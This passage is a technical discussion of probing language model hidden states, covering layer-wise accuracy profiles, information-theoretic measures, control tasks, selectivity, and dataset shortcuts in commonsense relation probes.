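| Training set | Best layer, counted from the end | Accuracy there (%) | Lowest accuracy in the 16 layers (%) | Accuracy at the last layer (%) |
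|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 15th | 71.9 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13th | 73.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 15th | 69.2 | 56.0 | 62.0 |

For ARC-Easy, the highest and lowest of the sixteen scores come from adjacent layers. Part of this variation probably comes from the way the probes generalise, since it's unlikely that one layer removes the information and later layers gradually rebuild it. Each score apparently averages results on the probe's own dataset and eight others, because the scores for the 16th layer from the end equal the paper's averages over nine test sets for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the three peaks are one layer from the edge of the range tested, so an untested earlier layer might have scored higher.

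Damirchi and colleagues call the choice of layer unprincipled and avoid it by training a classifier on the changes between layers across the whole network. This may detect correct answers better, but it does not locate the information at one depth.

### The centre of mass

Instead of the best layer, some researchers report an average position. Diera and Scherp use the centre of mass,

CoM = (the sum over layers l of l × a_l) / (the sum over layers l of a_l)

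where a_l is the accuracy at layer l and the numbering runs from 0 to L − 1. Dividing by L − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last). This statistic is more stable than the position of the peak, but for a reason that makes it uninformative. The weights are whole accuracies, including the part that guessing would achieve, so every layer gets a large weight and the average stays close to the middle.

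Three invented profiles for a two-choice task over twelve layers show the effect:

| Accuracy by layer | Centre of mass | After subtracting chance (0.50) | After subtracting the lowest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 everywhere, except 0.71 at layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Even rise from 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.50 up to layer 6, then 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 7 to 12 tied |

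In the second row, accuracy rises at every layer and peaks at the last, but the centre of mass is 0.52. Even when accuracy jumps from chance to perfect halfway up the network, the centre of mass is only 0.59. Almost any fairly flat curve gives a value near 0.5, so the values near 0.5 that Diera and Scherp found for every relation and model are weak evidence that the middle layers are special.

Tikhomirova and Wulff subtract the score of the lowest layer first, so that only differences between layers count. This makes the statistic sensitive to the shape of the curve, but also to noise. In the first row, a single point of accuracy at layer 3 determines the whole result. For a flat curve, no summary of position is informative, and a plot with error bars is more useful than any of these numbers.

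### Depth adds no information to the full set of hidden states

Even if layer 9 is clearly the best, the information need not have arisen there. Information theory makes this precise. Let Y be the label, such as whether UsedFor holds between two words, and let R_l be the hidden states of all tokens after layer l, taken together. The mutual information between them,

I(Y; R_l) = H(Y) − H(Y | R_l),

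is the amount by which knowing R_l reduces the uncertainty (entropy, H) about Y. A frozen model computes R_(l+1) from R_l and nothing else, so someone who already has R_l learns nothing more about Y from R_(l+1). One can therefore write the information in both together in two ways:

I(Y; R_l, R_(l+1)) = I(Y; R_l) + 0

I(Y; R_l, R_(l+1)) = I(Y; R_(l+1)) + I(Y; R_l | R_(l+1))

The last term can't be negative, so

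I(Y; R_(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; R_l).

According to the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information about the label but never add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT's output in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. If the assumption holds at every layer, a plot of total information about the label against depth is flat.

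Probe scores rise anyway because they measure something else. If KL stands for the average distance between the probe's probabilities and the best possible ones given the hidden states, then

H(Y) − the probe's average log loss = I(Y; R_l) − KL.

When I(Y; R_l) is the same at every layer, only KL can change. A rise in the curve then means that the probe makes better use of the hidden states, so the label has become easier for it to extract. (The equation is about log loss, but accuracy usually moves with it.)

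Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues illustrate how far a probe's score can differ from the total information in a hidden state. They compared multilingual BERT's hidden states with fixed word vectors, estimating how much more the hidden states reveal about a word's part of speech. They assumed that a hidden state also identifies its word, so the true difference can't be negative. But their estimate was negative in six of eleven languages, even though they used the best of 50 trained probes each time.

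Mutual information is an extremely permissive measure for commonsense relations. The words "knife" and "cutting" determine whether UsedFor holds, so the input vectors contain the full answer before the first layer, just as a country's name contains its capital. A perfect probe could extract the answer there only if the probe itself encoded what knives are for. Whether the model has this knowledge therefore depends on how much of the computation it has done before the probe is applied, which mutual information does not measure.

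### Probes that read one token

Most probes don't read all the hidden states. They read one token or an average over several, and for these the total can increase. The hidden state h_i^(l+1) depends on every token that token i can attend to, so it may contain information that h_i^(l) lacked. In "A knife is used for cutting", GPT-2's starting vector at "cutting" contains nothing about "knife", and attention can bring it in at layer 1. The only limit is

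I(Y; h_i^(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; R_l),

which means that a token can't gain more than the whole set of hidden states already had. A rise at "cutting" may thus be a real gain at that position even though the information has only moved there from "knife".

If different inputs always produce different hidden states, this exception matters mainly in the first layer. After that layer, a token's vector would already identify everything the token can attend to, so later layers could add no information to it. In practice, numerical precision and the probe's power are limited, so attention may continue to make a distant word easier for the probe to decode over many layers.

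The accuracy of a pooled probe, which reads the average of a sentence's word vectors, may also rise because the model has put the information into a form that averaging preserves. For example, GPT-2's input vectors have the same average for "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog", because averaging discards word order. After the first layer, each word's vector also depends on the words before it, so the two averages can differ.

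### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does grow when a model makes a label easier to extract. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty for this family is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve,

where f[x](y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label y for input x. The usable information is the improvement over probes from the same family that receive no input:

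I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. When V is a restricted family, computation can increase this quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. The coded text contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until someone deciphers it.

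The same happens with word pairs. Let a be +1 for "knife" and −1 for "bed", and let b be +1 for "cutting" and −1 for "sleeping". UsedFor holds exactly when a × b = 1. If all four pairs are equally common, a and b together provide one bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. But a linear classifier given a and b as separate inputs can't do better than guessing, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If a later layer writes the product a × b into the hidden state, the usable information rises to one bit while the total stays the same. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

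Part of the third premise therefore holds. Accuracy can rise between layers 5 and 6 because of something layer 6 computed, perhaps by applying what the model learned about knives in training. But whether that computation raises accuracy depends on the family of probes. A probe with a hidden layer could compute a × b itself, so its accuracy would not rise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a hidden state can have high total information but low usable information when the encoding is strongly non-linear. So when accuracy drops after layer 9, the later layers may have changed the format of the fact without losing it.

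Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be what researchers want to measure, but they warn that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. They also recommend always using the best available probe. That makes sense for estimating total information but not for comparing layers, because a perfect probe would produce a horizontal accuracy curve and hide any differences in ease of extraction.

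### Other reasons for a rise or fall

A readout that suits the last layer, such as the logit lens or BERTnesia's decoders, tends to favour late layers, but accuracy can still peak earlier. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, applied the logit lens to short stories about families, which the models had to complete with a word such as "daughter". In every model, family words received high probability from about two-thirds of the way up, and in almost every model their probability dipped in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the longest stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Part of this drop may be due to the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in the model's training. The fall in the last layers seems to reflect how the model would continue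 the text, rather than a loss of knowledge about families.

Forming a prediction can also reduce the information a layer holds about the current word. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* reports that left-to-right models gradually lose information about past tokens as they predict the next one. Masked models partly lose the token's identity while taking in its context, then recover it in the top layers. The accuracy of a probe at "knife" could therefore fall near the top of GPT-2 and recover near the top of BERT, even if both models had learned the same facts about knives. This agrees with Tikhomirova and Wulff, who found that under 1% of the best layers in GPT-style models were in the last fifth of the model.

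The way researchers obtain a word's vector matters about as much as the choice of model. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three methods:

- giving the model the word alone;
- putting it in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
- averaging its hidden states over 50 sentences from the web.

Probing the word alone gave lower scores than the other two methods for all 58 properties, and its scores varied more across layers and peaked later. A researcher who tested only isolated words could therefore find a late peak that mostly disappears when the same words appear in sentences.

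The spread of the hidden states can also change between layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that their effective number of dimensions generally declines with depth, and that in some models one or two dimensions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers. A probe with a penalty on large weights has trouble using a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, so its accuracy may fall in such layers unless the researcher first rescales every direction.

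A curve averages over items that may become readable at different depths. The even rise from 0.60 to 0.71 would result if one item in a hundred became readable at each layer and stayed readable, even though no single item rose gradually. Curth and colleagues found such differences in some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on stories with few family links began to rise several layers before accuracy on stories with more links. In most smaller models, the two rose together. Two commonsense datasets could therefore have different profiles in the same model because one has more obvious pairs, such as knife and cutting, than the other.

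### Scoring layers cumulatively

A probe at a single layer can't show whether the layer adds anything to those below it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore gave their classifiers access to several layers of a frozen BERT model at once. Each classifier reads a weighted mixture,

h_i = γ × the sum over layers k from 0 to l of s_k × h_i^(k),

and learns the weights s_k, which add up to 1, together with the scale γ. They trained one classifier on layer 0 alone, one on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from each new layer is

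Δ^(l) = Score(layers 0 to l) − Score(layers 0 to l − 1),

and the "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

(the sum over l ≥ 1 of l × Δ^(l)) / (the sum over l ≥ 1 of Δ^(l)).

Giving the classifier all the earlier layers as well as the current one shows which layers add information, which the ordinary curve does not. If layer 3 makes a label readable and layer 9 only keeps it readable, adding layer 9 does not raise accuracy. Accuracy is also less likely to fall when a late layer loses the information, because the classifier can still use the earlier ones.

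Tenney and colleagues tested eight tasks and found that the relevant information appears across BERT's layers in the order a traditional language-processing system would follow, with parts of speech first, then phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was fairly concentrated in a few layers. For the task closest to commonsense relations, naming the semantic relation between two words, the classifier weighted all layers nearly equally, and the harder examples became solvable gradually across almost the whole network. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents such relations poorly or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

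Tenney and colleagues' two measures also pointed to different depths. In BERT-large, gains were often highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights of the classifier with access to all layers were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to shortcuts, because many examples can be guessed from shallow statistics. If so, an early expected layer may mostly show that a dataset has many easy items.

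The expected layer has its own problems as a summary. It would be layer 7 if the cumulative scores followed the even rise from 0.60 to 0.71, with layer 1 as the baseline, but also if the whole gain came at layer 7, so readers need the separate gains to tell a gradual process from a sudden one. Gains can also be negative, because an extra layer sometimes causes the classifier to overfit, as Tenney and colleagues saw in the last one or two layers. If the score rose by 0.10 at layer 4 and fell by 0.02 at layer 24, the formula would give an expected layer of −1.

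Later work questioned this order. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, studied a Dutch BERT model and multilingual BERT, and found that even part-of-speech information was spread across layers with different specialities. They suggest combining layers instead of choosing the one with the best overall score. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence for a pipeline and judged it inconclusive. Using a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than those associated with depth.

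Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, also measure gains, but they separate a layer's improvement over the previous layer from its contribution to the model's overall performance. This improvement is more relevant to the question behind the third premise than the height of the curve is. However, it is specific to the probe used, and at a single token it may come from information that attention has moved there from other tokens.

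### What a layer profile supports

An accuracy curve can set an upper limit on the depth at which the model makes a relation readable. The hidden state after layer 6 depends only on the input and the first six layers. If a linear probe can identify UsedFor accurately from that state for words it wasn't trained on, and the same kind of probe fails on the input vectors, then the first six layers made the relation readable without the layers above. This holds even if accuracy rises a little further and peaks at layer 9.

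Profiles can also be used to compare properties when the model, words, probe and way of obtaining vectors are the same. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that properties such as word frequency tended to be readable in earlier layers than concreteness or emotional tone. They ordered the 58 properties by centre of mass in each model and compared the orders. With vectors averaged over many sentences, the rank correlation exceeded 0.30 for every pair of models and 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The agreement remained when they left out frequency and the variety of contexts in which a word occurs. The order is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but because they used the same method throughout, it may still depend on the use of linear probes.

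Suppose a UsedFor probe scores 0.60 on the input vectors, 0.75 at layer 6 and 0.76 at layer 9, with a standard error of 0.02. If control tasks rule out the probe and the dataset as explanations, then by layer 6 the model has made the relation easier for this kind of probe to read, and the relation remains readable at layer 9. The 0.01 gain between layers 6 and 9 is smaller than the standard error, so it isn't evidence that anything happened at layer 9 itself.

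## Control tasks, selectivity and shortcuts in the data

A probe for UsedFor can score well because the model encodes the relation, because the probe has memorised words from its training examples, or because something else in the dataset predicts the label. Control tasks, the best-known check on probes, test for memorisation but miss most other regularities in the data, which require different baselines and sometimes a different dataset.

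### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads a word's hidden state and chooses one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the same 45 tags at random for each word, with about the same frequencies as in the real task.
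3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

The control task gives each word a random tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account.

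| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mainly helps it memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the usual way to keep probes simple, but it slightly lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

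A probe with low selectivity could have scored well by memorising, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. A more powerful probe may also find real information that a simpler one misses. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe probably can't find some information about sentence structure. The same could be true of commonsense relations, which also link two words.

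### How selectivity can change the best layer

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers, using linear probes for part of speech. They also included in the comparison a network with untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Source of the hidden states | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
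| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. The ranking reverses because accuracy on the control task falls by 6 points from layer 1 to layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes partly rely on word identity to predict the tag, and that word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't establish that it represents parts of speech better, because a layer that made words harder to identify would gain selectivity even if it encoded nothing new. The reversal also depends on the task and the probe. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was more accurate and slightly more selective on layer 1.

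Control accuracy can therefore change the shape of a layer profile. If words become harder to identify in deeper layers, control accuracy falls, and selectivity rises even when accuracy on the real task stays flat. In the BERT-style models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, subtracting the control scores instead moved peaks away from the last layers. Plotting real and control accuracy separately shows which of them causes a change in selectivity.

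### A control task for ConceptNet relations

Suppose a probe classifies the relation between two words in a sentence as UsedFor, AtLocation, HasProperty, CapableOf or MadeOf. To build a control task, the researcher must decide whether to assign random labels to the head, the tail or the whole pair. The tail is a good choice because it often reveals the relation, as "kitchen" does for AtLocation.

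The researcher draws one of the five relations at random for each tail. If "kitchen" gets MadeOf, then (knife, kitchen) and (kettle, kitchen) both count as MadeOf in the control task. A probe that saw the first pair in training can label the second correctly by remembering "kitchen". In general,

control accuracy = q × m + (1 − q) × c

where q is the share of test pairs whose tail also occurred in training, m is the accuracy on those pairs, and c is the accuracy of guessing.

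In an invented example, suppose the five labels are equally common, so c is 0.2, and q is 0.8. At layer 3, the probe correctly predicts the random labels of familiar tails 90% of the time, which gives a control accuracy of 0.76. At layer 9, it does so 50% of the time, which gives 0.44. If accuracy on the real relations is 0.80 at both layers, selectivity is 0.36 at layer 9 but only 0.04 at layer 3, where the real score could come almost entirely from memorised tails.

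However, careful researchers keep the test words out of the training set. Then q is 0, and control accuracy equals c at every layer, whatever the probe's capacity. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, which lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, the best layer or the ranking of probes. In such experiments, only the split guards against memorising. Diera and Scherp kept their training and test words apart, so a control task of this kind would have given them no new information.

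The same happens when researchers shuffle the labels of individual examples instead of assigning one label per word. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline at every layer. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports that selectivity rose by 26.70 points across one layer while plain accuracy rose by 26.71. The paper acknowledges that its random labels don't measure probe capacity, and uses linear probes to limit capacity instead. This kind of control can still reveal errors, because a score above chance would suggest that duplicates or other information had leaked between training and test data.

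### Untrained models as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by comparing GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values. They used two ordinary classifier probes and one based on prompting. For the prompting probe, they trained 200 vectors placed before the input, and GPT-2 itself output a symbol for the tag.

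| Probe | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Reset GPT-2, real tags (%) | Reset GPT-2, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on the random tags falls sharply when the model is untrained, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The probe has to identify a word from its hidden state before it can assign the tag it learned for that word. Selectivity therefore can't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

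The two baselines also rank the probes differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 points. But on the untrained model it scores barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues trust the second result more, though they suggest noise in an untrained model may make it hard to train a prompt. In that case, the low score wouldn't show what the prompt can learn with a trained model.

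A probe's score on an untrained model depends greatly on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang's probe still scored 96.3% on untrained layers because those layers received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset the whole model and their linear probe scored 38.84%. For a commonsense probe, resetting only the layers helps show what the trained layers add to the word vectors. Resetting the whole model shows what the probe can get from its training data and the identity of the words alone. BERTnesia's large decoders would need both comparisons.

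### Prompts that learn the answers

Cloze probes seem safer because the model itself produces the answer, but only if the researcher doesn't tune the prompt on examples. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of a prompt with vectors and adjusted them until BERT answered more training facts correctly. On LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations, the average score rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%.

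Results from tuned prompts may reflect patterns in the training facts as well as what BERT already knew. Zhong and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict many test facts from the training facts alone, even though no fact was in both sets and one person's birthplace is little help in predicting another's. Always giving a relation's most common training answer scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. For "member of", it scored 59.6%, apparently because it had learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

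Tuned prompts can use these patterns too. When Zhong and colleagues reset all of BERT's parameters, their method still found prompts that produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model give the most common answer. AutoPrompt, an older method that searches for real words instead of vectors, got nothing right on the reset model. With trained BERT, however, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. A score of zero on a reset model therefore doesn't prove that a method learns nothing from its training data.

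Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that a model could predict from the training data from all the others.

| Prompt | Predictable facts (%) | Other facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Tuned vectors | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Tuning the vectors raised the score by 34.1 points on the predictable facts and 8.7 on the others. The smaller gain is better evidence that tuning helps retrieve facts already stored in BERT, although some facts in that second group may also follow patterns that the simple models missed.

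The experiment didn't include ConceptNet, where LAMA's frequency baseline scores much lower than the 22.0% it reaches on the Wikidata facts. But tuning could still exploit common answers in relations such as MadeOf, where a few materials are often correct. Ren and Zhu's method of switching off weights was also trained on recorded answers, so it needs the same check.

### Measuring the effort of learning

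Accuracy after training doesn't show how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how short a message can convey all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes the calculation with a sender and a receiver. If both use a probe that gives the correct label y_i the probability p(y_i | h_i), sending the labels costs

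−the sum over examples i of log₂ p(y_i | h_i) bits.

But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the message length must also account for learning it. In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label for K equally likely labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. If the probe needs many examples, the early blocks take more bits. The variational version instead accounts for the probe's complexity directly, by adding the distance between its learned parameters and a simple starting distribution to the message length, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains.

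Suppose a probe classifies 2,000 pairs into five relations. At first, each label takes 2.32 bits to encode. For simplicity, assume this falls to 0.5 bits in a single step, after 200 examples at layer 6 and after 1,000 at layer 3. Encoding all the labels then takes about 1,364 bits at layer 6 and 2,822 at layer 3. The final probes are equally good, so a plot of their accuracy would not show this difference.

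Voita and Titov report that this measure is more stable and informative than the scores of standard probes, and that it doesn't require a manual search for settings. It also penalises memorising, since a random label for an unfamiliar word takes the full number of bits to encode. Unlike a control task, it can therefore be informative even when the training and test words don't overlap. However, an easy shortcut also lowers the description length, for example if every UsedFor tail ends in "-ing" and the probe quickly learns this.

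### Controls in recent experiments

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, applied a control task to two relations close to commonsense knowledge, the colour of an object and the broader term for a word. The probe had 1,024 hidden units and could output any word in the vocabulary. A prediction counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's top ten.

| Model | Colour, real | Colour, control | Broader term, real | Broader term, control |
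|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.956 | 0.831 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.882 | 0.963 | 0.934 | 0.199 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.934 | 0.941 | 0.169 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.551 | 0.221 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.529 | 0.191 |

The control probe does better than the colour probe in every model, although the colour probe looks accurate on its own. The data contain only about eight colours, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without using the object. Four models have the same score on the real task, 0.882, which would be 15 of the 17 held-out objects. Perhaps the other two objects have colours that were rare or missing in training.

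Nadaf concludes that no decoder in the study could recover colour information that depends on the object. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because all eight possible answers could fit in the top ten, so a top-ten score hardly distinguishes between them. In the base Gemma model, the logit lens put the right colour in its top ten 72.9% of the time. Checking only the first answer would be a fairer test of whether a decoder can recover a particular object's colour, such as yellow for a banana.

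Of the 591 probes in Nadaf's results that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 scored below 0.10 on held-out test data. Nadaf presents this as the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, but it was already clear from the test scores. The control was more useful for colour, where test scores were high.

A control can also target a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would make the model answer correctly. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position.

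Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all states from one question on the same side of the split and used two controls. One gave every position its own random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between state and label. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had an average AUROC of 0.836 (0.5 is chance), against 0.615 for the random labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones. The real probes beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks in both models tested, so position alone can't explain the results.

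Shuffling within groups would also suit ConceptNet. A researcher could group the pairs by type of tail, such as places, activities and materials, and shuffle the relation labels within each type, separately in the training and test sets. The control probe could then still learn that places usually go with AtLocation, but not which words belong together. The control remains informative when the training and test sets share no words, because they still share types. If nearly all places have the label AtLocation, shuffling changes little and the control scores about as well as the real probe, so the researcher couldn't tell from this dataset whether the probe detects more than the type of tail.

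### Typical words and associations

High selectivity can also come from shortcuts in the data, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The control task's random labels remove every regularity at once, including the shortcuts. For example, a probe might learn that tails ending in "-ing" go with UsedFor and names of rooms with AtLocation. It can then label new pairs correctly without using the head. These regularities are useless in the control task, so control accuracy is low and selectivity is high.

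*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) described this problem for classifiers trained on fixed word vectors. The classifiers tended to learn which words are typical broader terms, such as "animal", instead of whether the two words in a pair are related. Keeping test words out of training doesn't fully solve the problem. A probe that has learned to associate "kitchen" and "garage" with AtLocation will probably do the same with "pantry", because the words have similar vectors. The grammar shortcut in the ATOMIC test also lets a probe predict the label without using the relation.

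Adding mismatched pairs such as (knife, sleeping) and (bed, cutting) improves the test, because the type of tail no longer reveals the answer. The accuracy of classifiers that see only the head or only the tail shows how much of the shortcut remains.

Even a probe that uses both words may detect only that they are associated. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. The relation is encyclopedic, but the setup resembles a commonsense test on word pairs.

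| Model | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.849 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| BERT-base | 0.856 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| BERT-large | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.808 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

All four models have high selectivity, but Word2Vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector, does about as well as BERT. The contexts in which country names occur therefore provide most of the information the probe needs. Neighbouring countries probably appear in similar texts, so a probe could succeed by detecting that two countries belong to the same region.

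The control also doesn't test what the probe can learn about individual countries. Liétard and colleagues shuffled the labels of the pairs, which put control accuracy at chance. But an island nation has few or no land borders, so a probe that learns to reject pairs containing "Iceland" in training can also reject new pairs containing it. Assigning each country a random label would have tested for this kind of memorisation.

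For commonsense pairs, a researcher can compare the probe with a classifier whose only input is how often the two words occur together, or choose unrelated pairs that are just as strongly associated as the related ones. For example, "knife" and "fork" often occur together, but a fork isn't a knife's purpose. A probe that labels (knife, fork) as UsedFor has learned association rather than the relation.

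### When the format gives away the label

Researchers often take each category from a different dataset, which gives a probe many more clues. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how misleading the result can be. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which stood for three types of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, with four answer options;
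- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction, also with four options;
- αNLI for abduction, where the model chooses which of two hypotheses better explains some everyday observations.

Linear probes trained on the last input token to classify three types of reasoning were near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. The later layers may separate the source datasets rather than the types of reasoning, because each type corresponded to one dataset. A probe trained to name the source dataset had the same labels under different names and also scored 100%.

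Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because every deduction question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counts as deduction. Removing the source also removes the label. To see why, leave out the other two features and suppose that the regression predicts each state as the average of its source. What remains is

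r_i = h_i − the mean hidden state of i's source.

These remainders average zero in every class. A linear probe starting from zero weights would adjust its weights for class k in proportion to

the sum over examples i in class k of r_i − (1/3) × the sum over all i of r_i,

which is also zero. Its best solution is then to ignore the hidden states and guess. This would happen even if the model had a perfect internal marker for deduction. The actual method used a slightly different regression and tested the probes on held-out data, so the result needn't be exactly 33.3%, but a fall to about chance was almost guaranteed.

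Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may also remove real information, and they leave a test without that step to future work. In another check, they used only the two benchmarks with four options, and the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options isn't the whole explanation. The remaining difference could lie in topic, vocabulary or reasoning. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. That is oddly low, because the number of options is enough to identify every αNLI question, and guessing between the other two types would bring the total to 66.7%.

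The result shows that this design can't distinguish type of reasoning from source dataset, but not that format accounts for everything. Separating reasoning type from source would take questions of different types from the same source, or several sources for each type, so that a probe trained on some sources could be tested on another.

Commonsense probes can easily have the same flaw. If UsedFor examples come from ConceptNet and xIntent examples from ATOMIC, a probe can distinguish them by the word "PersonX" or the length of the phrase. If every UsedFor pair appears in "A is used for B" and every AtLocation pair in "A is found in B", a probe can identify the relation from the template alone. Diera and Scherp avoid this by sharing templates across relations.

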